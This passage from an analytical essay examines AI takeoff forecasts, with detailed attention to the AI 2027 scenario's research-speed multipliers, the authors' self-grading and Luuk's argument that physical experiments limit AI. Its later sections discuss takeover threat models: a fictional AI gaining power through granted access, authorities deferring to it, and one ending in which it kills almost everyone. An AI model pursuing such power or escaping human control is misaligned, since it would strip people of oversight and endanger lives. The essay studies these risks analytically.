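A loop can also meet the condition for a while and then stop meeting it. Suppose a training run spends half its compute on each of two steps, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step ten times as efficient cuts the total compute by 45%, but improving it further can't bring the saving above 50%. Progress speeds up and then stalls, unless AI also learns to improve the other step. Cunningham and colleagues think such growth spurts are likely, because AI is much better at some parts of model training than at others.

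In an experiment by METR, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their results roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors' labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, and its returns diminished much more slowly. More copies of those agents would have found the same easy improvements faster, then run out. However, the agents' curve comes from one run, and a more capable model might find improvements that these agents missed.

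An acceleration could also remain narrow. AI might improve quickly at coding, mathematics and optimising its own training, but slowly at work that has no clear measure of success. This would be at most a partial takeoff, though it could become a full one if the narrow system discovered a much better way for AI to learn from little data.

Such possibilities make a short period of acceleration hard to interpret. Ord gives the example of an AI system that improves by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. Growth is speeding up, but three months of data can't show whether the acceleration will continue.

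### Experiments that would settle the main inputs

The models combine a few measured quantities with assumptions that matter just as much:

| Input | Current evidence | What would improve it |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Estimates from about threefold to tenfold a year | The training compute of models released since 2024 |
| Growth in research effort | Staff numbers have grown two- to threefold a year and chips about 3.3-fold | Companies' research spending on staff, experiments and running AI |
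| Whether labour can replace compute | Two opposite estimates from the same data | Trials that vary labour and compute separately |
| How much better AI adds to research | Staff surveys and code output | Trials that compare newer and older models on whole projects |
| Generation time | Frontier training runs can take three months or more | Regular reports from companies |

How much compute companies use to run AI researchers is especially important, and outsiders have almost no data on it. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, but it didn't give the share itself. The share could have risen from 0.1% to 10% or from 0.01% to 1%, which would mean very different things.

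The most useful experiment would randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive, and suggest using AI agents in place of human researchers. A shortage of chips would be a weak objection to an intelligence explosion if ten times as many agents with the same experiment budget made nearly ten times as much progress, and a very strong one if they made almost no extra progress. A cheaper but less reliable option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

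Another experiment would test small-scale discoveries on large models. Researchers could choose a hundred changes that improve a small model, predict how much each would help at a thousand times the compute, and train larger models to check. If the predictions were accurate, a company could do much of its research without large experiments. Only a few companies have enough chips to run this test at frontier scale.

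Even perfect estimates of λ and β would leave some of the standard model's assumptions untested. Economists have checked the model mainly against growth of a few per cent a year, while an explosion would multiply research effort many times over within months. The model also usually treats progress as adding more copies of the same AI, so Ord calls what it describes a labour explosion and says that researchers still have to model an intelligence explosion properly. The claim that a fully automated loop would keep accelerating currently rests on modelling, and the models disagree under plausible inputs.

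## Checking a whole scenario: AI 2027 as a worked example

The forecasting group AI Futures Project published the scenario AI 2027 in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the work, with co-authors Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as AI takes over its research. By the end of 2027, OpenBrain has superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. In one of the two endings, the company keeps racing a Chinese rival, and in 2030 its AI kills almost everyone.

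The scenario is easier to check than most because it gives dates and numbers. *When Decades Become Days*, a critique from Second Thoughts, still calls it the fullest account so far of how AI could transform the world. At the time, the team considered 2027 the most likely year, but its members' median dates were later. The audit below covers only how fast AI improves, not whether AI would turn against people, which needs separate evidence.

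### The steps and their grades

The most important number in the scenario is the progress multiplier. A multiplier of 3 means that OpenBrain improves its algorithms as much in one week with AI as it would in three weeks without it. Growth in computing power doesn't count towards the multiplier.

| Date in the scenario | What happens | Multiplier | Mechanism | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | AI assistants speed up research | 1.5 | Self-improvement loop, with people in it | Shown at scale |
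| January 2027 | A model called Agent-2 helps every researcher, and OpenBrain updates its weights daily | 3 | Self-improvement loop | Speed-up: shown at scale. Daily updates: shown in small systems |
| March 2027 | New algorithms produce a superhuman coder, and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies | 4 | Compute overhang | Modelled |
| June 2027 | AI does most of the research | 10 | Self-improvement loop | Modelled |
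| August to September 2027 | AI surpasses the best human researchers | 25, then 50 | Self-improvement loop | Modelled |
| November to December 2027 | AI becomes vastly better than people at research, then at everything | 250, then 2,000 | Self-improvement loop | Speculative |
| 2028 | AI directs the construction of robot factories | None given | Industrial growth | Speculative |

METR's finding that Anthropic's overall progress roughly doubled is the best check on the first two steps, but it must first be converted into a multiplier on algorithmic progress. Under the scenario's assumption that algorithms and computing power used to contribute about equally to AI progress, algorithmic progress has to triple for overall progress to double, as in Cotra's calculation. If AI caused the whole change, Anthropic had reached a multiplier of about 3 by October 2026, slightly ahead of the scenario.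 However, METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers implies a multiplier of only 1.8.

The scenario's March 2027 step depends on two new algorithms. One lets a model pass its internal state back to itself instead of thinking only in words. A token carries about 17 bits of information, while the internal state consists of thousands of numbers. Researchers at Meta tried this in 2024, but according to AI 2027, no leading company was known to be using it in its best models. AI 2027 says another technique could fill the same role.

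The other algorithm, iterated distillation and amplification, uses extra computing power to get better answers from a model, then trains the model to produce such answers directly. AlphaGo Zero improved in much the same way, but the rules of Go determined who had won each game. The method is much less certain to work for OpenBrain's AI, which has to judge things with no clear right answer, such as the quality of a research project.

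The number of copies is easier to believe. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) puts each copy's output at about 400 tokens a second, so 200,000 copies would produce about 7 trillion tokens a day. Chan and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's chips could already generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. It is doubtful whether each copy would match a company's best programmer. AI wrote most of Anthropic's code by May 2026, but that doesn't mean the company could do without its engineers.

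### How the authors graded their own predictions

The team has checked its predictions against events twice. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) found that quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. For example, the best score on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified was 74.5% in mid-2025, below the predicted 85%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The estimated effect of AI on research was behind the prediction, largely because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025.

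Progress on time horizons was 1.04 times the pace predicted by a typical run of the team's original model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the team's published curve, which contained an error.

In its update for the second quarter of 2026, AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the overall pace to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's. It also found that the scenario was clearly wrong to predict that China would merge its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026. Both gradings came before METR's assessment of Anthropic, so they don't include the strongest evidence that research has sped up.

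Forecasts of when full coding automation will arrive have moved both earlier and later. Two critics, Peter Johnson and the blogger titotal, found problems in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, which estimates when the superhuman coder will arrive. In episode 50 of the AXRP podcast (2026), Lifland said he had changed the model in response to some of titotal's points, but he rejected the argument that such forecasting has little value. A new model in December 2025 put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one.

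Kokotajlo then moved his median for an automated coder closer again, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The automated coder is a lower bar than the scenario's superhuman coder.

The AI Futures Project explains one way to estimate that date, which starts by subtracting 1 from the coding uplift (labour uplift for programming alone). Kokotajlo's central estimates are that the uplift is now 2, that the remainder doubles every five months, and that an automated coder requires an uplift of 20. The remainder has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. If the uplift were already 4, as Anthropic's staff estimated in the spring, reaching 20 would take 13 months.

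### How 118 years become one

Changing the start date doesn't change how fast the takeoff is. For that, Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimated how long human researchers would need to cover each part of the distance without help from AI and with no growth in training compute. They then estimated the multiplier at each milestone:

| Stage | Years of human research | Multiplier at start and end | Calendar time |
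|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 | 5 to 25 | 0.4 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

The calendar times follow from the other columns if the multiplier rises by the same percentage over each equal part of a stage. With M₁ as the multiplier at the start and M₂ at the end:

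calendar time = (years of human research / M₁) × (1 − M₁/M₂) / ln(M₂/M₁)

Altogether, research that would take humans 118 years takes about ten months. The full simulation, which allows for uncertainty in the human research times, gives a median of about a year.

The answer depends mostly on how high the multiplier can go. The 118 years of research would take almost 24 years if the multiplier never rose above 5, about five years if it stopped at 25, and only 13 months if it stopped at 250. The further rise to 2,000 therefore hardly matters, and the main question for a critic is whether AI can speed up research by much more than 25 times.

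Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the multiplier of 25 in three ways. First, they listed all the ways superhuman researchers could save time or computing power and multiplied the gains. This gave 417, which they rejected because it felt too high, even though a similar list was their main support for the multiplier of 5. The other two methods gave 26 and 24, but both relied on small surveys. In one survey, eight current or former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all friends of the team, compared a company made up of its best researchers with one made up of its median researchers. Their median answer was that research would go 6.25 times as fast at the first company.

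About half of that advantage came from research taste, which means choosing good experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. The multipliers of 250 and 2,000 depend on AI surpassing the best human researchers' taste by more than those researchers surpass their median colleagues. Nobody has observed this, and the argument for so much room above human ability is partly an analogy, so the steps in November and December 2027 get the lowest grade, even though their dates come from a formal model.

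Critics often object that tasks AI can't speed up will cap the multiplier. If those tasks take 10% of researchers' time, the cap is ten. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that AI could choose better experiments as well as run them faster. This is a good answer, but it makes the forecast depend even more on taste. If experiments can run only ten times as fast, each one has to be 25 times as valuable for the multiplier to reach 250.

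The forecast also implies high returns to research effort, with an r of about 4, which is above the top of Forethought's range. Kokotajlo and Lifland defend a high value by arguing that better algorithms can produce abilities that older ones would never reach with any amount of computing power. They compare the older algorithms to the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who they say would never catch up with the best chess programs even if he studied for billions of years.

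AI 2027 acknowledges that its forecast is uncertain. Even assuming a superhuman coder exists in March 2027, its 80% interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. Professional forecasters consulted for it expected AI to take about a year to progress from superhuman to superintelligent research, compared with its own estimate of 0.3 years.

The team's newer model also accounts for the time it takes to train each new AI, and AI Futures Project reports that this makes takeoff somewhat slower. On AXRP, Lifland gave a median of two years from automated coder to superintelligence, and about a one-in-five chance that it would take more than ten.

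Evidence about research taste would improve the forecast most. Lifland said almost nobody had publicly studied how quickly AI's research taste improves. AI Futures Project has since cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks with checkable answers. If the result also holds for open-ended research, it would strengthen the case for the steps from June 2027 onwards. Researchers could test this by asking AI systems and people to predict the results of the same unpublished experiments.

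### Which mechanisms the scenario needs

The self-improvement loop is essential because it produces every rise in the multiplier. Compute overhang is also essential, because OpenBrain needs enough chips to run hundreds of thousands of copies of its AI and a lot of room to improve its algorithms on those chips. In June 2027, the company stops launching giant training runs and keeps training its existing models instead.

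In-context learning plays a smaller but useful part. OpenBrain's models share long-term memories, and the AI that arrives in November 2027 can quickly teach itself new fields from available material. The daily weight updates serve much of the same purpose by making what the AI learns permanent. If these updates damaged older skills, as SEAL's did, the scenario would need another way for AI to keep learning.

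The scenario doesn't depend on grokking. In the race ending, AI researchers study grokking in tiny networks, but it doesn't make any model more capable. The scenario doesn't depend on emergent abilities either, though they could speed it up. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder will also be a superhuman researcher, which would be a sudden and very general gain. In the other 85% of cases, AI acquires the missing skills through further research. Proof that abilities always improve smoothly would rule out only that sudden gain.

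### Combining the grades

A chain of claims can be no stronger than its weakest necessary step. The evidence that AI speeds up research is good, but it can't raise the grade of the claim that superintelligence arrives within a year, because that claim also requires research speed multipliers nobody has seen. Errors in steps that aren't necessary matter less. In AI 2027, for example, China steals Agent-2 in February 2027. The theft intensifies the race, but AI could take over OpenBrain's research without it, so a failed prediction about China is only weak evidence against a fast takeoff.

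Specific details make any long story unlikely to come true exactly as written. Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that AI develops in the scenario. But he pointed out on AXRP that leaving out every unlikely event would be a mistake too. If a dramatic event has a 3% chance of happening each month, a story built from the most likely outcome each month will never include it, even though it has a 67% chance of happening within three years.

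Probabilities need more care than grades, because steps in a scenario often share causes. To use invented numbers, suppose a fast takeoff requires three things: AI automates coding, automated research becomes 25 times as fast, and progress then continues to superintelligence within a year. If each has a 50% chance and they are independent, the chance of all three is 12.5%.

Now suppose all three depend on whether AI can acquire good research taste, which has an even chance. If it can, each step has a 90% chance, and if it can't, each has a 10% chance. The chance of each step on its own is still 50%, but the chance of all three is much higher:

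0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 36.5%

Simply multiplying the three probabilities would have underestimated the risk by almost a factor of three. A forecaster can avoid this by asking how likely each step is given that the earlier ones have happened.

Alternative routes raise the total further. Suppose that if better software isn't enough, there is a 20% chance (also an invented number) that AI speeds up chip production enough to reach the same point soon enough. The total becomes 36.5% plus a fifth of the remaining 63.5%, or about 49%. A route that takes ten years wouldn't count, because the claim is about a takeoff that lasts months.

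Pieces of evidence can also share causes. The AI Futures Project estimated when an automated coder would arrive from time horizons, coding uplift and company revenue, and was encouraged that all three gave similar dates. But the same people chose the inputs for all three estimates. The group says it tried not to look at the results while choosing them, but acknowledges that its existing views may have influenced its choices. The agreement is some evidence for those dates, but weaker evidence than if three independent teams had made the estimates.

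### From research ability to power over the physical world

Even if AI became far better than people at research, it would still have to make things work outside a computer to build new weapons or an economy of robots. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that physical experiments would slow it down. A clever scientist can choose better experiments but can't make cells grow faster.

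Luuk lists the conditions for a sudden catastrophe. A superintelligent AI has to exist, and it must either have the necessary knowledge already or acquire it quickly. It then has to turn that knowledge into control over the world, become able to cause a catastrophe, and use that ability. If it needs new knowledge that only slow experiments can supply, the catastrophe can't be sudden, however intelligent the AI is.

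To estimate how much intelligence helps, Luuk simulated agents that search for useful discoveries by testing hypotheses. Let s be how often an agent picks the best available hypothesis instead of a random one, and q the chance that a random one works:

chance that a test succeeds = s + (1 − s) × q

If q is 10%, an agent with s = 0.9 succeeds 91% of the time and one with s = 0.1 succeeds 19% of the time, so the better agent progresses 4.8 times as fast. As good hypotheses become extremely rare, the advantage approaches 0.9/0.1, or 9, but can't exceed it.

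Even an agent with perfect judgement needed 902 units of time to finish in the simulated physical world, compared with 9.4 in the digital one, where each test took a hundredth as long. Mandatory authorisation delays also reduced the advantage of intelligence, from a factor of 8.6 to 2.8 in the digital world.

The size of these limits depends on Luuk's assumptions. If people choose the best hypothesis only 1% of the time, the maximum advantage of the better agent is 90 instead of 9. The simulation also doesn't let intelligence shorten a test, although a smarter researcher might replace some experiments with calculations or design one that answers several questions. The 902 units are only about nine physical tests, which would take the perfect agent nine months if each test took a month, or nine years if each took a year.

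The best reply is that AI may not need much new science to expand quickly. In AI 2027, superintelligence starts by converting existing factories, as governments converted car plants to make aircraft and tanks in the Second World War. The factories make robots, which help build better factories. A modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year, so AI 2027 suggests that a fully robotic economy might also double within a year. In the scenario, the factories are making a million robots a month by the end of 2028.

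This answers the objection about knowledge better than the one about speed. A factory that makes its own weight in cars hasn't reproduced its machine tools, chips or suppliers. Even if a robot economy doubled every year, it would need almost seven years to grow from 1% of the size of today's human economy to match it, so the scenario needs much faster growth for the robot economy to fill large parts of the world by 2030.

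Authorisation is another weak point in the scenario. The American and Chinese governments fear each other's weapons, so they speed up construction by creating special zones where they waive the usual rules. They might do this in a real arms race, but it would be a political decision that people could refuse to make. Even in the scenario, new medicines move slowly through the American drug regulator.

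The need for physical experiments would also not prevent the loss of control that AI 2027 describes. In the story, December 2027 is probably the last month in which people could plausibly have kept control of their future, and the robot factories don't appear until 2028. By mid-2028, the authorities almost always accept the AI's recommendations. The AI gains power because people give it access, which takes no laboratory work. Luuk accepts that purely digital routes are much faster, and recommends limiting what AI systems can do and what secrets they can reach.

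The claim that superintelligence would transform the physical world within a year or two is therefore speculative, and the evidence that the need for experiments would prevent this comes from a model with assumed inputs. Companies could provide better evidence by recording how long AI-designed factories take to go from plan to full production, and how much of that time goes to construction, testing and waiting for permits.
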